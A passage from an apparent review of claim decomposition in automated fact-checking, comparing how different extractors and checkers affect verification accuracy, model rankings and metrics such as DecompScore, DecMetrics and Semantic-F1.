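If checkers differ in what they handle well, an extractor could adapt to the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) merged FActScore's human-written atomic facts into texts with two, four, eight or sixteen facts and measured different checkers' confidence, defined as the gap between the probabilities a checker gives to "true" and "false". With retrieved passages, Llama 3 8B had the highest confidence on single facts, while a T5 model trained for fact-checking had the highest confidence on groups of four.

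Lu and colleagues then trained a small model, DyDecomp, to decide whether to split each unit in two, rewarding it when the checker's confidence rose. DyDecomp increased average confidence by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On texts with two or four facts from PerplexityAI, accuracy was on average 12 points higher with DyDecomp than with other extractors.

On ChatGPT's texts, by contrast, Lu and colleagues describe the improvement in accuracy as negligible, but accuracy fell on texts with four facts. Averaged over three ways of prompting the checker, it was 83 percent with FActScore's prompt and 64 percent with DyDecomp, even though the checker was more confident with DyDecomp.

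Both results may be due to the rule for combining verdicts, which passed a text only if all its units passed. Several of the other extractors have identical accuracy, 83.5 percent on ChatGPT's texts and 39.2 percent on PerplexityAI's, which is probably what a checker would get by rejecting every text. If so, most of the ChatGPT texts were false and most of the PerplexityAI texts were true. An extractor that produces fewer units causes fewer rejections, which would help on PerplexityAI's texts and hurt on ChatGPT's. DyDecomp produces few units, averaging 1.66 in a later comparison.

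*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* makes that comparison and trains an 8-billion-parameter extractor with a broader reward. The extractor first learns from examples written by a much larger model. It is then rewarded when the checker reaches the right verdict, when another model judges that its units meet a quality checklist, and when its output has the right format. Rewarding correct verdicts avoids DyDecomp's problem of a checker that is confident but wrong.

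Across six tests with MiniCheck as the checker, macro-F1 was 71.8 with the trained extractor, 69.8 with VeriScore's prompt and 65.5 with FActScore's. The trained extractor produced an average of 8.1 units, compared with 8.3 for VeriScore and 22.9 for FActScore. The same model with the new prompt but no training scored 69.2, so training added 2.6 points. DyDecomp scored 65.9, but with a different checker.

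### Evidence for each unit

A small unit is easier to judge only if the checker has the right evidence for it. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. They split the rumours into 1,169 units. Annotators labelled each unit true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. Qwen3-14B then judged whether each rumour was true or false, with different amounts of help. The table shows its macro-F1.

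| What the model received | Without labels for the units | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| The rumour and all the evidence | 56.4 | not applicable |
| Units, with all the evidence repeated for each | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| Units, each with its own evidence | 54.9 | 62.7 |

In Akhter and colleagues' experiments, splitting clearly helped, by about 6 points, only when the checker had both evidence matched to each unit and correct labels, which a real checker would have to work out itself. They conclude that splitting helps when the evidence matches each unit, but with matched evidence and no labels, it did worse than not splitting. When Qwen predicted the labels, the score was 59.6 with matched evidence and 43.4 with repeated evidence, although these figures come from a smaller set of rumours.

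On two other datasets, Akhter and colleagues had neither labels nor matched evidence, which is closer to how most systems work. Splitting made no clear difference on claims about COVID-19, but it lowered macro-F1 from 75.5 to 68.8 on MMM-Fact, a collection of claims from many fields.

They also argue that a label-predicting model does less damage if it answers "unverified" when unsure, but the evidence for this is weak. With matched evidence, labels from a more cautious model gave a slightly lower score than Qwen's (58.4), and that score varied widely between runs.

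### Fixed slots and flexible splits

Some extractors force every claim into the same form. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) compared splitting a claim into six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) with splitting it into as many atomic facts as it contains. The table shows accuracy on FEVER, a set of short claims about facts in Wikipedia.

| Model | Not split | Six slots | Atomic facts |
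|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 64.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7 | 69.0 | 88.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.7 | 61.1 | 93.3 |

The model can leave irrelevant slots empty, but a slot that contains only a place or a date is too vague to check by itself. A short claim often contains just one fact, so the flexible method has little to split. Across the study's twelve combinations of three models and four datasets, splitting into atomic facts raised accuracy in six and lowered it in six, by at most 7.4 points. Splitting into the six slots lowered it by as much as 27.6 points.

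Dey and Collomosse reduced the harm from slots by having the model compare the evidence with the full claim again before its final verdict. Where slots had lowered accuracy, this recovered about half of the loss. Gemma's accuracy on FEVER rose from 61.1 to 78.7 percent, still 10 points below its accuracy without splitting.

### Splitting or a different prompt

Prompts that ask for a split often differ in other ways from prompts that don't, so comparing them can confuse the effect of splitting with that of better instructions. Zhang (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. A model compared an answer with a reference text and labelled the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported, always in a single call and with similarly detailed instructions. One prompt asked the model to split the answer, another to judge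 the answer whole using a short list of criteria, a third to split the reference and look for each part in the answer, and a fourth to split both.

The next table shows accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers. Half of the tested answers were copies of the reference, and the other half covered only part of it.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
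|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Judge the answer whole | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Split the reference | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 |
| Split both | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 |

Splitting the answer did worst because the list of claims cannot include what the answer left out. GPT-4.1 detected 16 percent of the incomplete answers when it split the answer, compared with 87 percent when it split the reference. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting the answer did as well as judging it whole, or slightly better.

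Only the prompt for judging the answer whole mentioned completeness, so Zhang tried another splitting prompt that mentioned it too. Opus's accuracy on 50 ASQA answers stayed at 78 percent with splitting, compared with 88 to 94 percent for three versions of the whole-answer prompt.

A second check suggests that the output format matters more than the splitting. Zhang told the models to judge each answer as a whole but still fill in the same lists of claims that the splitting prompt required. This lowered Opus's accuracy from 88 to 80 percent, and adding the instruction to split lowered it only to 78. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 72 to 62 percent, then to 58. These differences are rough because the test had only 50 answers, so each one changes accuracy by 2 points.

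The ranking also depends on what "supported" means. Zhang relabelled 60 answers from the three datasets and accepted nine incomplete ones because everything in them was correct. With these labels, splitting the answer beat judging it whole for every model, but only by one or two answers.

### A correct verdict and a located error

None of these experiments shows that splitting reliably improves verdicts when a checker can already handle the whole text. In the earlier test of TriQua, all five models also did best on short claims when they checked them whole. The larger losses came from units without enough context or from splitting much more finely than the text required. Splitting has looked most useful for long texts with many separate claims, and for checkers that are most accurate on short inputs.

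But a verdict on the whole text does not show where an error is. Tang and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting, but they still suggest it for finding which part of a claim failed. Dey and Collomosse show that a correct verdict can also rest on the wrong evidence. In one of their examples, the model rightly accepts a claim but cites a passage about a different date.

To measure this, they had a separate model test whether the passage cited for each "supported" verdict entails the claim. On one of the datasets with several documents per claim, Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.4 percent accuracy without splitting, but only 29.7 percent of its "supported" verdicts passed the test. When claims were split into atomic facts, accuracy fell to 60.0 percent and the share that passed rose to 64.7 percent. This share rose in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, including the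 six where accuracy fell. Some of the rise may reflect how the methods cite evidence, because a "supported" verdict without a usable passage counts as a failure.

Splitting can also produce a correct verdict for the wrong reason. In the table of error rates at the start of this section, a text with ten units, one of them false, fails 87 percent of the time, but the checker catches the false unit only 80 percent of the time. In the remaining 7 percent, the text fails only because the checker wrongly rejected at least one true unit. With fifty units, the text fails 98 percent of the time, but the checker still catches the false unit only 80 percent of the time and wrongly rejects an average of two or three true ones. That may be acceptable for a filter that only has to block inaccurate texts, but an editor who relied on the list of rejected units would change several correct statements and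 sometimes miss the false one.

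## How much scores and rankings move

A new extractor can change every model's score and still leave the ranking as it was. If all scores fall by ten points, the new figures are no longer comparable with the old ones, but the best model is still the best. The order of two models changes only if the extractor affects them unequally. Suppose model A leads model B by *g* points, and a new extractor lowers A's score by *a* points and B's by *b*. A stays ahead as long as

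$$a - b < g$$

The way text is split into claims can change scores a lot without changing the ranking, as long as it shifts every model's score by the same amount. If it shifts some models' scores more than others, even a small effect can reverse the order of two models with close scores.

### Twelve models and seven ways of splitting

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner and colleagues tested this with biographies from the FActScore study, in which twelve language models, from GPT-4 to the small open model StableLM 7B, each wrote about the same 500 people. They kept the biographies and the checker fixed and changed only how the sentences were split. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are only of historical interest, but few studies isolate the effect of splitting so cleanly.

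Six of the seven methods prompt the same extractor model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One uses FActScore's prompt with its usual eight worked examples, and another uses the same prompt with fewer. A third keeps FActScore's examples but tells the model to split the sentence "as much as possible". The WiCE prompt has its own instruction and examples, and another prompt includes a grammatical parse that labels the role of each word.

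The remaining prompt draws on Bertrand Russell, who described atomic facts as properties of individuals or relations between them, and on neo-Davidsonian semantics, the approach behind Cattan and colleagues' question-answer pairs. Wanner and colleagues rewrote FActScore's 21 example decompositions by hand so that each unit contains one property of one thing or one relation between two things. In a test sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's films, only this prompt separated "suspenseful" from "thrilling".

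The seventh method, PredPatt, applies rules to a grammatical parse to find each predicate and its arguments. Its output is often ungrammatical, so a language model turns each piece into a sentence.

The twelve models form 66 pairs. The last column of the table shows how many of those pairs are ranked in a different order than with FActScore's usual prompt. These counts were calculated from the published scores.

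| Method | Units per biography | Average score | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 33.0% | 2 |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 33.8% | 0 |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | – |
| "As much as possible" prompt | 32.9 | 34.9% | 0 |
| PredPatt (parser) | 33.2 | 24.1% | 3 |
| FActScore's prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 35.3% | 1 |
| Russellian prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 0 |

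The number of units does not predict the score, and their content evidently matters more. The Russellian prompt produces more than twice as many units as WiCE's, yet both give an average of 33.0 percent. PredPatt and FActScore's prompt produce almost the same number of units, but their averages are 11 points apart.

The worked examples in the prompt also seem to affect the number of units more than the instruction does. Telling the model to split "as much as possible" hardly raised the number, because the examples were the same as FActScore's. Rewriting the examples in the Russellian style raised it by a third.

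The next table gives the scores of all twelve models with four of the methods.

| Model that wrote the biographies | FActScore's prompt | Russellian prompt | WiCE's prompt | PredPatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 51.1 | 54.8 | 35.6 |
| ChatGPT | 52.2 | 48.2 | 51.4 | 36.8 |
| Alpaca 65B | 46.9 | 44.0 | 42.8 | 36.5 |
| InstructGPT | 43.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 31.5 |
| Alpaca 13B | 40.8 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 30.0 |
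| Alpaca 7B | 36.9 | 35.0 | 33.7 | 27.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35.2 | 32.4 | 34.0 | 21.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.1 | 31.1 | 31.8 | 23.3 |
| MPT-Chat 7B | 26.2 | 24.8 | 24.4 | 16.1 |
| Oasst-pythia 12B | 21.2 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 11.7 |
| Dolly 12B | 16.7 | 16.5 | 13.9 | 10.4 |
| StableLM 7B | 13.5 | 13.8 | 11.6 | 8.2 |

The Russellian prompt produces the same model ranking as FActScore, but the gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 42.4 to 37.3 points because GPT-4 loses 4.8 points and StableLM gains 0.3. With WiCE's prompt, InstructGPT overtakes Alpaca 65B, and Vicuna 7B overtakes Alpaca 7B.

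With PredPatt, GPT-4 falls from first to third, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B, and the two Vicuna models swap places. GPT-4 had led Alpaca 65B by 9.0 points, but PredPatt lowered GPT-4's score by 20.3 points and Alpaca's by only 10.4, which put Alpaca 0.9 points ahead.

Part of the reason is that PredPatt handled some models' sentences worse than others'. About 17 percent of the units it extracted from GPT-4's biographies did not follow from the sentences they came from, compared with 6 percent for Alpaca 65B. Some units were nonsense, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's education. Others were too odd for any source to support, such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights.

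Wanner and colleagues also calculated scores after removing every unit that its original sentence did not support. With PredPatt, GPT-4 then rose to second place at 43.8 percent, ahead of Alpaca 65B (39.4) but still behind ChatGPT (45.1). Such a filter can remove claims the extractor invented but can't restore any it missed.

### A high correlation with a different winner

Studies usually summarize the agreement between two rankings in one number. Two common choices are Spearman's *ρ* and Kendall's *τ*. If no models are tied,

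$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = 1 - \frac{4D}{n(n-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models, *d* is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings, and *D* is the number of pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders. Both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

When PredPatt replaces FActScore's prompt, GPT-4 moves two places in the ranking and four other models move one place each. The squared rank differences sum to 8, so *ρ* is about 0.97. Three pairs change order, so *τ* is about 0.91. Both correlations are high even though the two methods rank different models first.

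Neither formula gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. With twelve models, swapping the top two lowers *ρ* to 0.993, and so does swapping the bottom two. Most pairs of models are also too easy to rank to be a useful test of an extractor. With FActScore's prompt, 57 of the 66 pairs are at least five points apart, and almost any method will find that GPT-4 writes more accurate biographies than StableLM. For the top three models alone, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.5.

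A third measure, Pearson's *r*, compares the scores instead of the positions. It equals 1 whenever one set of scores is a rising straight-line function of the other, so it is 1 even if one extractor's scores are all exactly 20 points lower than the other's. A high *r* therefore doesn't show that two extractors give interchangeable scores.

The new winner is also uncertain. With PredPatt, only 1.2 points separate the top three models, and a different sample of people might well reorder them. We can be more confident that GPT-4's clear lead over Alpaca 65B disappeared.

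### Refusals and short biographies

Some of the largest changes in the ranking came from scoring rules unrelated to the form of the units. Wanner and colleagues compared their scores for FActScore's prompt with those Min and colleagues published for the same biographies. The two sets of scores are highly correlated (Pearson's *r* = 0.979), but the rankings differ. In the original study, ChatGPT came first (60.4 percent) and GPT-4 second (59.9 percent), and Vicuna 13B came fifth, compared with eighth in Wanner and colleagues' scores. Five of the 66 pairs of models are in a different order, more than with any of the other six ways of splitting.

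Wanner and colleagues' results may differ from Min and colleagues' because they replaced the original extractor model, an older and more expensive version of InstructGPT. A more likely cause is that they left refusals in the data, whereas Min and colleagues averaged only over the prompts that a model answered. Wanner and colleagues' extractors also split answers such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information" into claims, which are unlikely to score well when checked against Wikipedia. This would lower the score of a model that often refuses, but wouldn't affect one that always answers.

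The filtered scores support this explanation. Removing units that the original sentence did not support raised ChatGPT's score with FActScore's prompt from 52.2 to 59.9 percent, although it removed only about 0.6 of 33 units per biography. The filter probably left many refusals with no units, so they were left out of the average. With the filter, GPT-4 still ranks first and ChatGPT second, but the order from third place down matches the original study.

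The two swaps with WiCE's prompt also disappear after filtering, probably for a different reason. Each had moved an Alpaca model down one place. Alpaca's biographies are short, and FActScore penalizes short texts. WiCE's prompt splits coarsely, getting only about 11 units from an Alpaca biography where FActScore's prompt gets about 17, so the same biography looks shorter. Alpaca 13B's score with WiCE's prompt rises from 35.1 to 40.2 percent after filtering, even though the filter removes only about 0.1 units per biography. That is hard to explain unless the filtered scores leave out the penalty. If so, the coarse split changed the ranking mainly through the length penalty, and without that penalty the twelve models would rank identically with WiCE's prompt and FActScore's.

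### Replacing the extractor model

Newer studies mostly keep the form of the units and replace the model that writes them. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) changes the extractor and the checker one at a time, which makes their effects easy to compare. The test has 801 questions about medicine, finance and law. A model answers each question either in a single turn or at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. The score is the F1 of precision and recall, both measured against a reference answer.

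Chen and colleagues normally used Qwen2.5-32B as the extractor and Qwen2.5-14B as the checker. They replaced each in turn with GPT-4o and rescored four models.

| Model and setting | Usual pipeline | New extractor | New checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single question | 28.99 | 29.54 | 38.06 |
| GPT-4o, conversation | 28.08 | 29.24 | 37.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3, single question | 24.33 | 24.51 | 33.82 |
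| Qwen2.5-72B, single question | 24.30 | 24.47 | 32.37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, single question | 24.06 | 24.41 | 32.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, conversation | 21.37 | 21.50 | 29.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, conversation | 20.31 | 20.97 | 28.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3, conversation | 19.49 | 19.54 | 29.19 |

The new extractor raised the scores by between 0.05 and 1.16 points and kept all eight rows in order, so Spearman's *ρ* is 1.000. Even DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama kept their order on single questions, where their original scores were within 0.3 points of each other. The new checker raised the scores by 7.9 to 9.8 points and reversed the order of two pairs of neighbouring rows, which lowered *ρ* to 0.952. RefChecker's correlations with human judgments, described earlier, also depended more on the checker than on the extractor.

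The perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Recall compares the whole answer with a fixed, hand-corrected list of reference facts, so a new extractor can change only the precision half of the score. The eight rows also come from just four models. The experiment replaced the extractor model without changing the kind of unit it extracted. It shows that two capable models can split answers similarly, but not what would happen with triples or longer self-contained claims.

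Chen and colleagues' main finding, that models do worse at the end of a conversation, held with every combination of extractor and checker. GPT-4o's drop was only 0.9 points with the usual pipeline, 0.3 with the new extractor and 0.2 with the new checker. DeepSeek's drop stayed between 4.6 and 5.0 points, so it depends much less on the choice of extractor or checker.

Different extractor models don't always agree so well. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), six models extracted claims from the same Arabic news articles. Gemma 27B found 14 claims per article on average and GPT-4o found 22, with as many as 72 in one article. Each model then judged which of its own claims appeared in summaries by five models. The study calls the share of an article's claims that a summary preserves "completeness". This measures coverage, so a low value doesn't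 mean that the summary is inaccurate.

| Judge | Claims per article | Average completeness | Model with the most complete summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 13.95 | 0.290 | ALLaM |
| ALLaM | 15.65 | 0.798 | Claude 3.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 15.75 | 0.366 | ALLaM |
| Jais-70B | 15.78 | 0.311 | ALLaM |
| Llama-70B | 15.91 | 0.233 | ALLaM |
| GPT-4o | 22.44 | 0.144 | ALLaM |

The average score for the same five summarizers ranges from 0.144 to 0.798 depending on the judge. Alotaibi and colleagues warn that a judge that extracts a few broad claims may give higher scores than one that extracts many detailed claims, and GPT-4o, which extracted the most, did give the lowest average. But the number of claims can't explain most of the difference. ALLaM, Qwen and Jais all extracted between 15.6 and 15.8 claims per article, yet their averages were 0.798, 0.366 and 0.311. ALLaM probably extracted claims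 that were easier to find in a summary, or accepted looser matches.

The ranking was more stable than the scores. All six judges ranked Jais's summaries last, and five ranked ALLaM's first. The exception was ALLaM itself, which ranked Claude's first. Llama, Qwen and Gemma gave the same order for all five summarizers, while the other three judges each placed at least one model differently, in the middle or at the top. Alotaibi and colleagues recommend comparing summarizers only under the same judge, which is sensible for any score that depends on an extractor.

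A 2026 study of veterinary advice used more recent models. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, had six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer questions with quotations from scientific articles. Gemini 3 Flash split parts of the answers into 4,068 claims, and veterinary students and practitioners judged whether the quotations supported each one. They also rated from 1 to 5 how much harm the claim could do if it were wrong. The score is

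$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j^{\,p}\,(1 - v_j)}{\sum_j w_j^{\,p}}$$

where *v*ⱼ is 1 if the quotations support claim *j* and 0 otherwise, *w*ⱼ is its harm rating, and *p* is 2.426. A claim with a rating of 5, such as a drug dose, therefore counts about 50 times as much as a claim with a rating of 1. Splitting a harmless remark into several units barely affects such a score. Splitting a dose into several units still gives it extra weight.

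Kartáč and colleagues checked how 120 passages were split into claims and found problems in 11. In five cases the split slightly changed the meaning, and the rest included incomplete splits and unresolved pronouns. Correcting the problems by hand changed the affected passages' scores by an average of 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is 0.006 when averaged over all 120 passages. Three passages changed by more than 0.1, but with a good current extractor, mistakes in the split may hardly affect an overall average.

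They also repeated the whole procedure with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B in place of the original extractor. This changed the correlation with the experts' unnormalized scores, which add up the weights of the unsupported claims, by 0.04 to 0.05. But the experts had judged only the original claims, so a new list could agree less well with their scores simply because it was different. Kartáč and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from the quality of the split. The correlation varied more when they kept the claims fixed and replaced the model that checks them and rates their harm. It was 0.75 with Gemini 3.6 Flash, 0.65 with the smaller Qwen3.5 35B and 0.40 with MedGemma 27B, a medical model.

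### Disagreements that average out

Rankings can be stable even when two pipelines disagree about many individual claims. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate VeriScore in a single step. VeriScore takes about 100 seconds per response because it handles each sentence and claim separately. The new model, which is more than six times as fast, receives the whole response with search results for its sentences and lists the claims with a verdict for each.

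VeriScore and the faster method gave the same verdict on 66 percent of VeriScore's claims and different verdicts on 18 percent. The faster method omitted another 15 percent. The two methods' scores for individual responses still had a correlation of 0.80. When Rajendhran and colleagues averaged each of twelve models' scores over 100 prompts, the correlation rose to 0.94, although some models changed rank.

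Averaging cancels disagreements that are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but not those that consistently favour one model. Both methods clearly separated the closed models from the open ones, so many of the comparisons were easy here too. The experiment also changed the extractor, the evidence and the checker together, so the 0.94 doesn't show how much the extractor alone matters.

In a manual review of 21 responses, the faster method invented no claims but left some out in about 29 percent of the responses. In half of these, it extracted claims only from the last few sentences. Such omissions could distort rankings because they may not be random. A model that makes most of its errors early in long answers would score higher than it should, yet the correlation with VeriScore could stay high if the other models were unaffected.

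The correlation can also be low. When Rajendhran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same combined task with three worked examples instead of training, its scores for individual responses correlated with VeriScore's at only 0.33. It extracted no claims in about 29 percent of cases.

### Ranking errors from the checker

None of these comparisons shows which ranking is right, because that requires human labels. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five checkers on eleven collections of human-labeled texts. Most of the collections treat each sentence as one claim, so splitting errors have almost no effect on the results. For each pair of systems, the paper tested whether the human labels showed a statistically significant difference in error rates, and whether each checker's verdicts showed the same.

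On average, GPT-4 Turbo either found a significant difference where people found none or missed one that people found for 26 percent of the pairs. The rate for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a version of MiniCheck, was 20 percent. None of the checkers reversed a significant difference.

These figures are not comparable with the 3 to 5 percent of pairs that changed order with WiCE's prompt and PredPatt, so they don't show that the checker matters about five times as much as the extractor. Wanner and colleagues counted reversals between two automatic methods, on models whose scores were far apart, whereas Godbole and Jia counted departures from human labels, on systems whose scores were mostly close together. *KnowMT-Bench* is better evidence that the checker matters more, because it changes one part at a time on the same answers. Amatya and colleagues' experiments show that the choice of evidence can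 also reorder models.

Godbole and Jia's results show that a checker's errors can affect some systems more than others. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's estimate of the room for improvement was 7.3 points too high for small systems but off by only 0.8 points for large ones. The checkers also tended to accept false sentences that copied much of the source's wording and to reject true ones that paraphrased it heavily, which favors systems that copy. An extractor can increase or reduce this advantage, since the units it rewrites may be closer to the source's wording or further from it than the original sentences were.

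Checker errors grow when a single unsupported sentence fails the whole summary. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported sentences by up to 12.9 points and the share of failed summaries by up to 29.8. Two checkers with the same overall accuracy can also err in opposite directions. On the same summaries, MiniCheck's RoBERTa version overestimated the remaining room for improvement by 11.2 points, and GPT-4 Turbo underestimated it by 12.3. A company that switched from one to the other could therefore report a large change without having altered its model.

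## How to tell whether a decomposition is good

Researchers judge a decomposition by comparing its units with the original text, because when two extractors lead to different scores for the same text, the scores can't show which list of units is better. They mostly check that each unit follows from the text, is small, and is self-contained, and that the units together include everything checkable without repeating one another.

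A decomposition often can't have all five properties. For example, the invented sentence "The leader fell just before the finish of the 1998 Oslo Marathon, so Lena Holm won" could be split into "The leader fell just before the finish" and "Lena Holm won." These units are small and don't overlap, but neither identifies the race. Naming the race in both makes them self-contained but adds some repetition, and the causal link is still missing. A third unit, stating that Holm won because the leader fell, restores the link but repeats the other two. Keeping only that third unit avoids the repetition but hardly splits the sentence.

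Smallness is the hardest quality to define. Metropolitansky and Larson leave it out of their tests because splitting has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" obviously contains two claims, but an extractor could also produce "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists".

### Counting supported units

Wanner and colleagues propose a measure called DecompScore. A checker decides whether the original sentence supports each unit, and the score is the average number of supported units per text:

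$$\text{DecompScore} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\ \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,\text{the original sentence supports } a\,]$$

where *Y* is the set of texts and *A*<sub>*y*</sub> the list of units from text *y*. On the FActScore biographies, the Russellian prompt scored 42.3, FActScore's prompt about 32, PredPatt 29.2 and WiCE's prompt 20.0.

Unlike factual precision, this formula doesn't divide by the number of units, so it mostly measures how finely an extractor splits. WiCE's prompt ranks last because it produces fewer units, even though the original sentences supported about 99 percent of them, compared with about 97 percent of the Russellian units. Wanner and colleagues describe its coverage as high too, but reject it because its units are too large.

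Overlapping units also raise DecompScore. In the two sentences that Wanner and colleagues examined by hand, every method always attached the date or the place to the statement that Alfred Hitchcock passed away. Adding that statement on its own would raise the score by one, although the longer units already imply it. *DecMetrics* similarly objects that an extractor could get a very high score by repeatedly paraphrasing the same claim.

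DecompScore is also unsuitable for comparing extractors that add context. The checker receives only the original sentence, so it may reject a unit that correctly replaces "he" with a name from the previous sentence.

Counting missing facts can create the opposite bias, in favor of extractors that produce coarser units. *VeriFact* (2025) uses GPT-4o to look for incomplete and missing facts, and attributes some extractors' low counts of these to their coarser units, which leave fewer gaps to find.

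### Testing for missing content

Metropolitansky and Larson test separately whether units follow from the text, how much of the text they cover, and whether they include enough context. To test whether a unit follows from the text, they give GPT-4o the unit, its source sentence, the user's question and the same surrounding text that the extractor had. This avoids DecompScore's problem with added names.

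Their coverage test works on pieces of information called *elements*. One prompt lists a sentence's elements and labels each as verifiable or not, and a second checks whether the extractor's units cover each element. An extractor loses points for missing a verifiable element and for explicitly including an unverifiable one. For example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two verifiable elements, the numbers of stars and stripes, and one unverifiable element, "iconic". The units "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" miss both numbers and include "iconic", yet they would pass a test that only checked whether the extractor had found a claim in the sentence.

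The table shows the results for the four extractors. The last column gives the share of units that passed the context test described below, which used Google searches.

| Extractor | Units that follow from the text | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements left out | Units with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
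| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

No extractor is best on every measure. Claimify labelled the most elements correctly (87.9 percent, against 76.9 for second-place DnD), but that score gives equal weight to including an opinion and missing a fact. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overlooking errors might prefer DnD for its coverage, although about one in nine of its units doesn't follow from the text. VeriScore's units are almost all faithful, but they miss 44 percent of the verifiable elements. Some of these omissions may be by design, since VeriScore has its own rules about what is verifiable.

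### Testing for missing context

People find it hard to judge whether a unit is self-contained. A claim that "the court" helped George W. Bush become president by stopping the Florida recount doesn't name the court, but only one court fits. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if Smith was discussing only electric vehicles, a search could find him opposing regulation of something else, and the claim would fail.

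Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether the missing context changes the verdict. GPT-4o rewrites each unit with as much context as possible. The system then searches for evidence and reaches a verdict for the original and the rewrite separately. A unit passes if nothing was missing or if the two verdicts agree for compatible reasons. It also passes if the evidence found for the original supports both versions but the search for the rewrite finds no support.

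With either of two search engines, the short and long versions got conflicting verdicts for 11.5 to 13.5 percent of units, depending on the extractor. Some of these conflicts may come from the searches rather than the context, because the two versions lead to different queries. In another 7 to 10 percent, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one didn't support the long one. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" could pass because of a page about a building architect, when the text was about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

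But more context isn't always better. For 5 to 7 percent of units, only searching with the short version found evidence that supported both versions. The share that passed differed by at most 2.4 percentage points between extractors.

### Completeness, repetition and similarity

*DecMetrics* defines three scores. *Completeness* is the probability, according to a small model, that all the units together entail the original text. *Correctness* is the share of units that the text entails. These two correspond to the two halves of the earlier logical test for a lossless split. The third, *semantic entropy*, measures variety. The model puts two units in the same cluster if either entails the other, and the score is

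$$H = -\sum_{C} P(C)\,\log P(C)$$

where *P*(*C*) is the share of units in cluster *C*. Four units with different meanings score log 4, or about 1.39. If the extractor then repeats one of them four more times, the score falls to 1.07. But if it repeats each of the four once, the shares don't change and the score stays at 1.39. A sentence with only one fact should produce one unit, which scores zero, so entropy isn't a fair way to compare texts of different lengths.

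The small model was trained on Qwen3-32B's decompositions of Wikipedia summaries. It labelled 99.1 percent of similar test examples correctly, but only 83.3 and 72.0 percent on two general entailment tests. A model trained for those tests scored 94.9 and 94.0 percent. The incomplete examples in the small model's training data were missing whole units, so the 99.1 percent doesn't show whether it would detect a missing "because" or "only".

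CREDENCE (Tran et al.) compares an extractor's list of units with a reference list. Its *Semantic-F1* converts every unit into a vector that represents its meaning. Precision is the average similarity between each extracted unit and the closest reference unit, recall is the average similarity between each reference unit and the closest extracted unit, and F1 combines them. Several extracted units can match the same reference unit, so the score doesn't penalize a fine split, but it also doesn't penalize repetition, which a separate repetition rate measures.

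Semantic-F1 is 15 to 32 points higher than a score based on shared words for the same lists. Tran and colleagues present this as an advantage. Semantic-F1 does give credit for paraphrases, but a higher score doesn't by itself make a measure more accurate.

Another of their scores, the *entity preservation rate*, is the share of the original sentence's names, dates and amounts that appear anywhere in the units:

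$$\text{EPR} = \frac{|E(S) \cap \bigcup_i E(c_i)|}{|E(S)|}$$

where *E* finds the entities in sentence *S* or unit *c*ᵢ. One of their examples gives 1905 as the year of Einstein's special relativity and 1921 as the year of his Nobel Prize. An extractor that swapped the two years would still get a perfect rate, because every entity appears somewhere.

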